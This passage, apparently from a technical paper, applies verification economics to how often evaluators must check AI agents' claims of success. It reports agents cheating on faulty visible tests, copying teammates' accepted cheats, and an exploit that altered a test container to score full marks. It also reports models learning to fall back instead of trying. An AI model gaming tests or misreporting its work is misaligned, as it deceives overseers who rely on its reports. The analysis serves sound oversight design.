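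The investor doesn't need to verify a report of a high return, because a firm would gain only by understating what it can pay. An AI agent has a reason to claim success falsely, so its claim of success corresponds to the firm's report of a low return, and an admission of failure corresponds to payment in full. The evaluator can accept admissions of failure without a check as long as the agent gains nothing by making a false one.

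Townsend also found a weakness in this contract. If the investor verifies every low report, a firm that lies is certain to lose by it. The investor can therefore verify slightly less often without making a lie worthwhile, which saves the two sides part of the verification cost. Townsend proved this saving only for an example with two possible returns, and called it a major criticism of the non-random scheme. In the running case, checking every claim would cost 3.50 per task, while checking half would cost 1.75 and still deter lies.

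*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) extends the analysis of random audits. Its model applies to a tax authority that doesn't know what a taxpayer owns, and a report of low wealth corresponds to an agent's claim of success. The authority can commit to a policy, and its audits are always right. The taxpayer cares only about average wealth and can't lose more than it has. In an efficient scheme, the probability of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the authority never audits the highest report. In one example with three wealth levels, the best policy audits the lowest report with probability 3/5 and the middle one with probability 1/5.

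A more surprising result is that honest taxpayers do at least as well with an audit as without one, because the authority takes a larger payment at first and returns some or all of it if the audit confirms the report. The same idea can reduce how often an agent must be checked. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 instead of 1 for an unchecked claim, earns 2 for a claim that passes a check, and still loses 1 for a false claim that fails one. At a check rate of 1/3, the agent gains nothing on average by lying, since the expected gain of (2/3) × 0.5 equals the expected loss of (1/3) × 1. A successful agent still earns (2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 2 = 1 on average, and the evaluator's loss falls from 1.75 to about 1.17 per task.

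Taken to an extreme, this would mean enormous rewards for the rare claim that passes a check, or enormous penalties for the rare lie. Border and Sobel rule out both. They cap rewards because a promise to pay an arbitrarily large sum is hard to believe, and penalties because nobody can pay more than they own. The refund also makes it harder for the authority to commit to an audit, since it already knows that the report is true and would learn nothing, but would have to give money back. If the bandits can't be trusted to return anything after searching a village, the best they can do is always search after some reports and never after others.

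Mookherjee and Png, in a 1989 paper on taxation and insurance, allowed for taxpayers who dislike risk. They too found that a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove true. As in Townsend's example, random audits do better because auditing every report deters more than is needed. But taxpayers' dislike of risk limits how useful large, rare rewards can be. A reward a thousand times larger is worth less than a thousand times as much to them, so offering it in one case in a thousand is worth less to them than the smaller reward paid every time.

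More recently, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, studied how to divide a good among people who all want as much as possible when only a fixed number of them can be audited. The best policy combines targeted random audits with deliberate changes to how much people receive. An evaluator that can run only a few checks could similarly lower the reward for the claims that are most tempting to fake, which reduces *g* and therefore how often those claims must be checked.

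### Many agents and a fixed budget

All of these models leave open what happens when several outcomes are stable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that after an evaluator commits to a policy, a large population of agents settles on the equilibrium that is worst for the evaluator. It also assumes that audits make no errors and that no single agent is large enough to affect the totals.

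This pessimism matters even at the threshold. When the checking rate is exactly *g*/(*g* + *P*), a failing agent is indifferent between lying and admitting failure. Von Stengel can assume that it complies, because the inspector could always raise the rate slightly. In an example from Das and colleagues with a threshold of 1/4, the evaluator's payoff is 0.25 in the worst equilibrium at exactly that rate and almost 1.875 just above it. The evaluator therefore has to check slightly more than half of the claims in the running case. No exact rate is optimal, because the evaluator could always choose one a little closer to the threshold.

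When agents can make several kinds of false report, they will choose the most profitable one. Once the other kinds are less profitable than that one, checking them more often wastes money. The solution is to set audit rates so that every kind of lie has the same payoff, up to a small margin. Das and colleagues call these rates *equalised*, but the rates themselves are equal only if all claims carry the same stakes, as when the evaluator simply accepts or rejects. Suppose "partly done" earns an agent 0.5, "done" earns 1, and a lie that a check exposes loses it 1. To make both lies worth nothing, the evaluator has to check a third (0.5/1.5) of "partly done" claims and half of "done" claims.

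That conflicts with concentrating checks on suspicious claims. In the refund example, the evaluator checked all 16 claims without a confirmation from the payment tool and none of the 74 with one. An agent that knew this and could forge a confirmation would attach one to every false claim. To deter false claims, the evaluator must check at a rate above *g*/(*g* + *P*) in every group that a lying agent can get its claims into. It can then use any remaining checks on the claims it finds most suspicious.

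A fixed budget of checks can sustain either honesty or widespread lying. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and the evaluator can make 400 checks. If the agents are honest, they claim success on 700 tasks, the evaluator can check 57% of those claims, and an agent would lose by lying. If they claim success on all 1,000, the same 400 checks cover only 40% of claims, and agents gain by lying. Das and colleagues prove that for budgets up to a certain size, no policy can rule out the second situation. With two kinds of report, that size is the number of tasks times *g*/(*g* + *P*), or 500 here.

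With slightly more than 500 checks available, the evaluator can promise to check over half of the claims even if every agent claims success. No failing agent then gains by lying, so only 700 agents claim success and the evaluator runs about 350 checks. The other 150 must stay available even though they are never run. This reserve may matter more for AI agents than for taxpayers, because a thousand agents may be copies of one model, and an update can change all their reports at once.

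Deterring false claims isn't always worthwhile. Das and colleagues find that when nearly everyone qualifies for the best treatment, letting the rest pretend to qualify can be better than deterring them. In the running case, if an agent always claims success, accepting every claim leads to an average loss of 100 times the agent's failure rate, while deterrence leads to an average loss of 2.5 times its success rate. Accepting everything is therefore better if the agent fails at fewer than about 2.4% of its tasks. An evaluator that doesn't know the failure rate can learn which policy to use by trial. Das and colleagues give an algorithm for this whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero over many rounds.

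### Gains and penalties for an AI agent

In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses *g* and *P*. If an accepted claim earns a reward of 1, an admitted failure 0 and an exposed false claim −1, then *g* = *P* = 1. If 40% of claims are checked, false claims earn 0.2 on average and admissions earn 0, so training makes false claims more common. If 60% are checked, false claims earn −0.2 on average and training makes them rarer. The model doesn't need to know or think about the check rate for training to have these effects.

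It is also easier to commit to a checking rate here than in most settings economists study. Strausz worried that nobody can easily tell whether a principal checked with the promised probability. A developer can write that probability into the training code and log every random draw, but may still be tempted to lower it when the checks stop finding false claims.

Rare checks with huge penalties are probably less reliable in training than the formula suggests. With *P* = 99, a check rate of 1% is enough by the formula. But if the model makes 100 false claims during a stretch of training, there is a 37% chance that no check exposes any of them, in which case they all earn a reward. The average reward matches the formula only over a much longer run, and by then the model may have learned to lie.

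*g* and *P* are harder to identify after training. When a company rejects a fixed model's claim, the model loses nothing unless the verdict is later used in training. The model may still respond when it is told about a checking policy, but how strongly it responds has to be tested.

### What agents did when they saw verdicts

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran such experiments on 20,111 agents, most of them copies of the model GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the experiments, code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled as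 accepted, so a successful cheat was a false success that the evaluator had accepted.

The agents responded to what they read about the policy. Among 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence and with an empty record of teammates' work. All of the agents ran on fixed weights, so a model can respond to a checking policy without being trained on it.

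Agents responded much less to signs of enforcement. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 96% of agents cheated. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalised, 68% cheated. This drop is consistent with deterrence theory, but most agents still copied the cheat after reading that an audit had caught it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

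This does not directly test the deterrence condition, because Vaid did not vary the check rate or the size of the penalty, and the set-up took no reward away from the agents themselves. An honest solution was also bound to fail the visible tests. An agent that wanted acceptance and expected no penalty therefore had nothing to lose by cheating, even if it thought a reviewer would almost certainly reject the code. Under the deterrence condition, we would expect some cheating in that case.

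Vaid offers another explanation: the record showed agents how to pass the test. The economic models assume that everyone already knows how to lie, so publicising a punishment can only discourage lying. Here the notice of punishment came with a working example of a cheat. In a separate experiment, the same model cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no cheats, less than the 68% after a cheat and its punishment. An evaluator might therefore do better to tell agents how often it checks without showing them the false claims it has caught. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

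Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often in later work. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the notes of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated. The false-accept loss *A* should include these later failures if agents can see each other's verdicts.

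The need for deterrence varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 needed none on this task, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. One line about an audit was far from enough to deter GPT-5.6-luna.

An evaluator therefore needs to know how its own agent responds before it relies on checking half the claims. The table gives the loss per task in the running case for agents that misreport different shares of their failures under either policy.

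| Share of failures that the agent misreports | Loss when checking half of the claims | Loss when checking all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.75 | 3.50 |
| 12% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 4.25 |
| 100% | 17.5 | 5.00 |

Checking half the claims is cheaper only if the agent misreports fewer than about 12% of its failures. Checking every claim costs at most 1.75 more per task and prevents a loss of up to 17.5. The evaluator can tell which row applies because the half it checks is a random sample of all claims. If clearly more than 5% of the checked claims are false, the policy isn't deterring this agent, and the evaluator should check every claim.

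## What if the evaluator can withhold acceptance but not punish?

The deterrence condition *q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *P*) assumes that the evaluator can impose a penalty *P*, but many evaluators can't. A company can refuse to pay for a task that an agent falsely says it completed, but it can't fine the agent. An agent caught in a false claim can then lose its reward but nothing more, which economists call *limited liability*. Pass-or-fail rewards in training have the same effect. If an accepted claim earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a failing agent gets 0 whether it admits the failure or a check exposes its lie.

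With no penalty (*P* = 0), the evaluator has to check every claim of success, which costs 3.50 per task in the running case. Even if it checks 99% of claims, a false claim earns the agent 0.01 on average, which is more than the zero it earns by admitting failure.

Some agents might admit failure anyway, but an evaluator shouldn't count on this lasting through training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examined whether models that disclose their failures keep doing so under reinforcement learning that rewards only the task's outcome. It found that the habit was unstable, and that models from training runs with a shared history could later diverge in how they reported failures.

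### Paying for an admitted failure

The remedy is to give the agent something to lose. Let an admitted failure earn a share *r* of the reward for success. A false claim earns 1 if the evaluator doesn't check it and 0 if it does, so lying earns 1 − *q* on average. Lying doesn't pay when this is no more than *r*, or

*q* ≥ 1 − *r*

This is the earlier condition with *g* = 1 − *r* and *P* = *r*. If an admission earns half the reward for success, the evaluator has to check half of the claims, and if it earns nine tenths, a tenth of them.

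As before, the evaluator should check slightly more often than the formula requires, because at a rate of exactly 1 − *r* a failing agent is indifferent between admitting failure and claiming success. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) notes the same weakness in its audit rule for people with high or low claims on a limited resource, under which honesty need not be the only equilibrium.

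In training, rewarding admissions is nearly the same as punishing lies. Rewards of 1 for an accepted claim, 0.5 for an admission and 0 for an exposed lie are rewards of 1, 0 and −1, halved and then raised by 0.5. If every run ends in one of these three ways, adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. A penalty nine times the gain from lying corresponds to a reward of *r* = 0.9 for an admission. The problem with pass-or-fail training is that an admission earns the same reward as an exposed lie, and a developer can change that.

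The evaluator can reward an admission without accepting the work. It can record the refund as not issued, pass the case to a member of staff, and still give the agent *r* for admitting it.

### Reports on a scale

Often the agent reports how well it did, and its reward depends on that report. Meir and colleagues describe a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call a few of them in to retake it. True scores lie between 0 and 1, and every student wants the highest grade possible. The teacher's rule must make honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do, never give an honest student less than their true score, and never give anyone a grade below a fixed minimum, which is 0 under limited liability.

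Their solution has a single cutoff, γ. It works as follows for a student who reports a score *x*:

1. If *x* is at or below γ, the teacher doesn't check and gives the grade γ.
2. If *x* is above γ, the teacher checks with probability (*x* − γ)/*x*.
3. A student above the cutoff who isn't checked, or whose score the check confirms, receives *x*.
4. A student whom the check exposes receives 0.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the rule gives these results:

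| Reported score | Chance of a check | Grade if the report is true | Average grade if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column shows why students tell the truth. Every lie earns γ on average, since a false report of *x* earns *x* with probability γ/*x* and otherwise earns 0. An honest student receives their true score or γ, whichever is higher, so no lie can do better. Neither amount depends on what other students report. Weak students, whose true scores are below γ, receive more than those scores, and Meir and colleagues call this excess the *bias*.

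No rule that meets the three requirements can do better than the cutoff rule on both bias and checks. Under any such rule, lowering the grade of exposed liars to the minimum only makes lying less attractive, so we can assume they get the minimum. Let γ be the most that a liar can then expect. Honest students must all expect at least γ, or some of them would lie, so the bias is at least as large as under the cutoff rule. An unchecked report of *x* must earn at least *x*, because it might be honest. A lie of *x* therefore earns at least (1 − *q*)*x*. This can't exceed γ, so *q* must be at least (*x* − γ)/*x*, which means the rule checks at least as often as the cutoff rule.

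The tradeoff depends on how the scores are distributed. For the 2022 results of the SAT, the American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues found that checking 20% of students would keep the average bias below 5% of the grade. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a bias of 5% would require checking about 32% of students. The rule works better when scores vary less, because the cutoff can then be close to most students' true scores. Removing the bias entirely requires a cutoff no higher than the lowest true score. If some students deserve 0, the teacher then has to check everyone who reports more than 0.

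In the paper's tax example, a grade of 1 means paying no tax and a grade of 0 means losing one's whole income, which is the penalty for cheating. No honest taxpayer in the data has a grade below 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.6 creates no bias, and the authority audits 30% of people. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 reduces that to 14.6%, with an average bias of only 0.003.

The teacher doesn't need to know the distribution of scores in advance. It can set each student's cutoff from the other students' reports, so no student can influence their own cutoff. With *n* students, this adds at most 1/*n* to the average bias and requires no extra checks.

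An agent that either completed its task or didn't has a true score of 1 or 0. With γ = *r*, the rule gives a reward of *r* for admitting failure, without a check, and checks a claim of success with probability (1 − *r*)/1. This is the 1 − *r* rule again, and the proof shows that no lower rate works if every unchecked claim of success must receive the full reward.

An evaluator can check less often if it drops that last requirement and gives a smaller reward for unchecked claims, as in Brzustowski and Erlanson's policy. Suppose an unchecked claim earns 0.8 instead of 1, and admitting failure earns 0.5. Lying then earns (1 − *q*) × 0.8 on average, where *q* is the check rate, so checking 37.5% of claims instead of 50% is enough to make lying no better than admitting failure. However, successful agents' average reward falls to 0.875.

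### Agents that compete for one reward

When several agents want the same reward, the natural way to withhold it from one is to give it to another. Suppose two coding agents each write a patch for the same bug, and a company will merge only one. Each agent knows how valuable its patch is to the company, wants its own patch merged, and has nothing to lose except the merge. If the company merged whichever patch was reported to be more valuable, both agents would claim the maximum value.

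In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best rule for this kind of problem when a check reveals the true value. The company names one *favoured agent* in advance and sets a threshold for the others. If no other agent reports a value above the threshold, the favoured agent wins without a check. Otherwise the company checks the agent with the highest reported value minus the cost of checking, and that agent wins if the report is true.

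If each patch is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 and a check costs 0.08, the threshold is a reported value of 0.4. At that value, the company is indifferent between its two options. Merging the favoured agent's patch unseen yields 0.5 on average. Taking the better of that patch and one worth 0.4 yields 0.58 on average, or 0.5 after subtracting the cost of the check.

So if agent 1 is the favoured agent and agent 2 reports 0.3, the company merges agent 1's patch, even though it may be worth only 0.1. If agent 2 reports 0.7 and agent 1 reports 0.6, the company checks agent 2's patch and merges it. The company runs a check 60% of the time and gains about 0.61 on average after paying for the checks. It would gain 0.59 by always checking the higher report and 0.5 by picking a patch at random.

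Neither agent can gain by lying, even if the agents see each other's reports. Agent 2 never wins without a check. Agent 1 wins regardless of what it says when agent 2 is below the threshold, and can win only through a check when agent 2 is above it.

The company should favour the agent whose work is harder to check, because it checks the favoured agent least. If checking agent 1 cost 0.18 instead of 0.08, agent 1 would be the better one to favour. The company should also lean towards agents with higher or more predictable values. But the favoured agent may still rarely win. In one example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, the favoured agent is expensive to check and worth 1 on average, and its rival is almost free to check and worth between 0.99 and 1.99. The favoured agent wins slightly more than 1% of the time.

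#### When the liar keeps part of the prize

A company may discover a patch's true value only after merging it, when the agent has already had some of the benefit. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2016) assumes that the principal always learns the truth afterwards at no cost, but can then take back only part of the prize. For example, a new employee who exaggerated their skills keeps the salary earned before being dismissed.

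If a liar keeps 40% of the prize, an agent with a poor patch will lie unless honesty gives it at least 40% of the top report's chance of winning. The company therefore has to choose poor patches fairly often and limit the advantage of good ones. If patch values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best policy is to ask each agent only whether its patch is worth more than about 0.61. With two agents, one that says yes wins about 79% of the time, and one that says no wins about 32%.

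The company gains 0.61 on average, compared with 0.67 if it could see the patches' values. Inviting more agents doesn't help. With ten agents, the best patch would be worth 0.91 on average, but the company would still gain only 0.61, because it has to keep the same ratio between the chances of good and poor patches. A company that can learn a patch's value only after accepting it may therefore gain little from running many agents on the same task and asking each to rate its own work.

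#### Fewer checks than prizes

Erlanson and Kleiner (2025), in *Optimal Allocations with Capacity Constrained Verification*, consider several identical prizes and a fixed number of checks that is smaller than the number of prizes. Some winners must then go unchecked. For honesty to pay, the chance of a check after each report must be at least

chance of winning with that report − chance of winning with the lowest report

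If the highest report always wins and the lowest wins with probability *r*, this is 1 − *r*. An agent that admits failure gets a chance in a lottery instead of a payment.

The paper's example has three agents, two prizes, one check and values spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent wins on merit if its report is among the top two and above about 0.45, or if it is the highest and between about 0.35 and 0.45. The principal checks one of the merit winners at random, and a lottery distributes any remaining prizes. Agents with the lowest values win about 35% of the time. The total value of the two winners averages 1.223, compared with 1 for a pure lottery and 1.25 if the principal knew every value. With only one check, the principal therefore gets nearly nine tenths of the improvement over a pure lottery that full information would bring.

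This rule works only if agents don't know each other's reports. If an agent with a poor value knew that two others had very high ones, it would see that no prize was left for the lottery, and it would do better to lie and hope that the single check fell on someone else. AI agents that share notes, or that are copies of one model working on the same problem, could well know this, so the favoured-agent rule is safer for them.

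### An agent that can try again

Future chances can also reward honesty. *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) models an agent who finds one new project each period and learns whether its quality is high or low. The principal can accept only one project in total. The agent wants a project accepted, whatever its quality and preferably soon, and there are no payments. The paper's main example is a chief executive who brings possible acquisitions to a board. A coding agent that tries one approach after another until the evaluator accepts its work is in much the same position.

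An agent that honestly reports low quality keeps its chance of being accepted later. If a check exposes a lie, the principal never accepts anything from that agent afterward. The agent's value from continuing therefore acts as *r*, and the principal must check a claim of high quality with probability 1 minus that value.

When checks take few enough resources and there is plenty of time, the best policy sets a deadline at which the principal accepts whatever the agent has. As the deadline approaches, an honest agent is closer to certain acceptance and has more to lose by lying, so the principal can check less. Suppose the deadline is the fifth period, each project has a 30% chance of being good, and each period of delay makes acceptance worth 10% less to the agent. The principal then checks claims that a project is good 23% of the time in the first period, 20% in the second, 16% in the third,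 10% in the fourth, and never in the fifth.

Whether an evaluator should follow this pattern depends on its losses. Accepting anything at the deadline makes sense when a poor result is tolerable or very unlikely to be all that remains. Li and Libgober show that if a low-quality project is worse than none and time is short, the principal may instead check more often as the deadline approaches, and may check every claim in the last period. The running case looks more like this situation, since accepting a failure carries a loss of 100.

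The pattern also changes when a check costs more than a good project is worth. The principal then starts without checks and discourages lies by sometimes refusing a project that the agent calls good and ending the search. It begins checking only later. Once it does, a good project is sure to be accepted, and the prospect of this makes honesty more attractive to the agent in the earlier periods too.

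### Does paying for failure weaken effort?

If a high *r* reduces the number of checks and costs a developer nothing, it is tempting to set it close to 1. The trouble is that an agent then gains little by succeeding. Let effort cost the agent *k*, in units of the reward for success, and raise its chance of success by *d*. Assume that the check rate is high enough for it to report honestly. Effort turns a reward of *r* into a reward of 1 with additional probability *d*, so it is worthwhile only if

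*d*(1 − *r*) ≥ *k*, or *r* ≤ 1 − *k*/*d*

Since the check rate must be at least 1 − *r*, it must be at least *k*/*d*. If effort costs 0.1 (*k*) and raises the chance of success from 20% to 70% (*d* = 0.5), *r* can be at most 0.8, and the evaluator has to check at least 20% of claims. If *k* is larger than *d*, the agent won't try at any *r*. The table keeps *k* at 0.1 and gives the loss in the running case while the agent still completes 70% of its tasks.

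| Reward for an admission, *r* | Lowest check rate | Loss per task | Smallest rise in the chance of success that repays effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.50 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.75 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.70 | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.35 | 100 points |

An evaluator could easily miss the damage. With *r* = 0.9, the agent in this example stops trying and completes only 20% of its tasks. It makes fewer claims, all of them true, so the evaluator's loss falls to 0.10 per task. That loss counts wrong verdicts and checks but not the work the agent no longer does, so the evaluator has to track the success rate separately.

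The idea of effort can apply to a language model. A training reward that penalizes each step or token gives the model a reason to stop early, and the agents in OverclaimBench left files unread in most of their reviews.

Something similar can happen in training even when the model has no reason to avoid effort. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers models that can fall back instead of giving an answer, by undoing their changes, telling the user they are stuck or handing the task to another model. The obvious scheme gives the highest reward for success, a lower one for falling back and the lowest for failure. In the worst case, a model trained this way always falls back and stops solving the task.

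If the trainer checks every answer and *r* is 0.5, a model that solves 20% of its tasks earns an average of 0.2 per attempt but 0.5 for falling back. Training then favours falling back before the model has had a chance to improve. A model that could recognise its failures would earn more by trying first and admitting failure afterwards, averaging 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This suggests that a high *r* is most dangerous early in training and with models that are bad at judging their own work. The trainer could reduce the danger by starting with *r* below the model's success rate and raising it as the model improves. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* proposes a different training method, which keeps up the pressure to solve the task while encouraging the model to fall back when success is unlikely.

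The limit on *r* also loosens if the evaluator can see effort. If the trace shows whether the agent opened the files or ran the tests, the evaluator can withhold both rewards when the agent made no real attempt, so giving up at once earns nothing. But this encourages agents to fake effort, since opening a file is much easier than reading it.

### Checking effort as well as claims

Rewarding admissions undermines the earlier conclusion that an evaluator can accept them without a check, because an agent that skipped the work can now collect *r* by saying that the task was impossible. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies this problem in a long-term relationship. A visa officer on a fixed wage should review each application before approving or rejecting it, but reviewing takes effort and the officer prefers one of the two decisions. An audit shows whether the officer did the review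 and what the review found. The authority's harshest penalty is to dismiss the officer.

When trust is low, the authority audits both decisions, because an officer could otherwise skip the reviews and always choose the decision they prefer less. As audits confirm the officer's work, the authority audits less often, and eventually it audits only the decision the officer prefers. If an AI agent gains more from claiming success than from admitting failure, the evaluator would at first check some admissions of failure as well as claims of success, and later only claims of success.

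Those early audits become unnecessary if the officer prefers one decision strongly enough. In Ahmadzadeh's model, the authority never needs to audit the less preferred decision if the chance that a review supports the preferred one, multiplied by the officer's extra benefit from it, exceeds the cost of a review. This condition has the same form as *d*(1 − *r*) > *k*. But each unaudited decision that the officer prefers lowers the authority's trust, and after enough of them the authority dismisses the officer, even one who did every review honestly.

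The need to motivate effort also sets a minimum audit rate here. For an officer with no preference between the decisions, the chance of an audit times the present value of the job after passing it must be at least as large as the burden of doing a review. The authority needs fewer audits when that value is higher. Ahmadzadeh finds that the authority always benefits from promising a lighter workload after enough successful audits, however little audits cost. The promise reduces auditing in every period before the lighter workload begins, and the authority loses work from the officer only after that.

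A language model presumably doesn't value a lighter workload, but training over a long series of tasks could make later rewards affect its behavior. Suppose that admissions earn nothing and the agent expects to earn 0.7 on each of five more tasks after this one. If an exposed lie ends the series, the agent risks losing 3.5 in future rewards as well as the present one, so a check rate of 1/(1 + 3.5), or about 22%, is enough to deter a false claim. On the last task, the agent has no future rewards to lose, so the evaluator has to either always check the claim or reward an admission.

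## What changes when the check itself makes mistakes?

The rules so far assume that a check is always right, but a staff member may open the wrong customer's account, or a query may find the entry for an older refund. Suppose that a check passes 90% of real successes (*s* = 0.9) and catches 80% of real failures (*t* = 0.8), so it wrongly fails 10% of successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures.

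### The interval for checking shrinks

An evaluator that follows such a check pays for it and still gives some wrong verdicts. Its expected loss is

*c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*A*

The second term comes from successes that the check fails, and the third from failures that it passes. Checking beats rejecting when this total is below *pR*, and it beats accepting when the total is below (1 − *p*)*A*. Solving both conditions for *p* gives the new interval:

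(*c* + (1 − *t*)*A*) ÷ (*sR* + (1 − *t*)*A*) < *p* < (*tA* − *c*) ÷ (*tA* + (1 − *s*)*R*)

When *s* = *t* = 1, these thresholds equal those for a perfect check. With the imperfect check in the running case, they are 25/38 and 75/82, so the interval between them shrinks from 0.25–0.95 to about 0.66–0.91.

The lower end moves much further than the upper end because a pass no longer proves success. For the 16 refund claims without a confirmation, *p* is 0.5. A pass raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, which is still below the 0.833 needed to accept. The evaluator would reject these claims whatever the check found, so checking them has no benefit even if it adds nothing to the loss. The total loss on the 90 refund claims is then 360, the same as with no check. With a perfect check, it is 280.

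The same check would be useful to an evaluator that couldn't see the traces. That evaluator would put *p* at 0.89 for all 90 claims. Checking them all would lose 810, compared with 1,000 for accepting them all.

### How accurate a check has to be

For claims that the evaluator would otherwise reject, a check saves *psR* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*A* − *c*, which rises with *p*. For claims that it would otherwise accept, a check saves (1 − *p*)*tA* − *p*(1 − *s*)*R* − *c*, which falls as *p* rises. The saving is therefore largest where the evaluator switches from rejecting to accepting, at *p* = *A*/(*A* + *R*). Substituting that value into either expression gives

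(*s* + *t* − 1) × *AR*/(*A* + *R*) − *c*

If this is not positive, the check saves nothing at any *p*. So some claim is worth checking only if

*s* + *t* − 1 > *c*(*A* + *R*)/(*AR*)

In the running case the right-hand side is 0.3. Statisticians call *s* + *t* − 1 Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes, such as a coin flip. The check with *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8 has an index of 0.7, so it is worth at most 0.7 × 16.7, or about 11.7.

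| Check | *s* | *t* | *s* + *t* − 1 | Check when *p* is between | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.95 | 11.7 |
| Running example | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 and 0.91 | 6.7 |
| Lenient | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.79 and 0.90 | 3.2 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.55 and 0.86 | 3.2 |
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.25 | never | – |

The lenient and strict checks have the same index but suit different claims. The strict check almost never passes a failure, so a pass can justify accepting a claim that the evaluator would otherwise reject. The lenient check almost never fails a success, so it is better for claims that the evaluator would otherwise accept.

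### How faulty real checks are

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official scoring of six agent benchmarks by running it on solutions whose correctness they could establish separately. They usually took a benchmark's reference solution and either damaged it slightly, for example by removing a step, or changed it in a way that kept it correct. The table counts only the scoring defects they confirmed by running such a solution.

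| Benchmark | Tasks | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | 33 tasks accept a slightly wrong run; on 24 more, a run that does nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference patch with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 verdicts change when the judge sees the same input again; 47 correct paraphrases fail |
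| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The last two rows understate the defect rates. Many of the reference solutions didn't work in the auditors' set-up, which left only 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 TB-Science tasks to test. Among those, the defect rate is 18% for Terminal-Bench and 8% for TB-Science.

Most of the defects make the scoring too lenient. One program in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals from a data-processing job but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to. It gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the scoring caught only 53% of the slightly wrong runs on average, though it never rejected a harmless variant. With *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.53, an evaluator with the running losses should use such a check only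 when *p* is between 0.78 and 0.91. Real failures are often cruder than these constructed ones, so the scoring may catch more of them.

A run that does nothing passes the database comparison on 24 tasks, all of them airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. It gets full marks on 23 of them, so a few of the successes in Advani's airline data may have been failures.

Model-written checks tend to err in the opposite direction, rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' check-generating tool, running on GLM-5.2, produced checks that rejected 89% of the damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, counting a missing verdict as an error. The index is 0.34, just above the minimum of 0.3, and the interval runs only from 0.80 to 0.84. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025)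 reports a similar split in mathematics, where model judges tend to credit wrong solutions and rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones.

Error rates also depend on what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify. Against an agent that uses this exploit, *t* is 0 no matter how many ordinary failures the check catches.

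### What a second check adds

One obvious remedy is to run a second check when the first one passes, and accept the claim only if both pass. If the checks make their mistakes independently, a failure passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing and the probability stays at 20%. The table starts from a claim with *p* = 0.5.

| Errors of the two checks | Failures that pass both | Successes that pass both | *p* after two passes |
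|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 81% | 0.95 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 10% | 85% | 0.89 |
| Identical | 20% | 90% | 0.82 |

If a second check makes the same errors as the first, *p* stays below 0.833 and the evaluator should still reject. Even if the errors are independent, a second check adds little for its cost of 5, since it only lowers the point at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.66 to 0.60.

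The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

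*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

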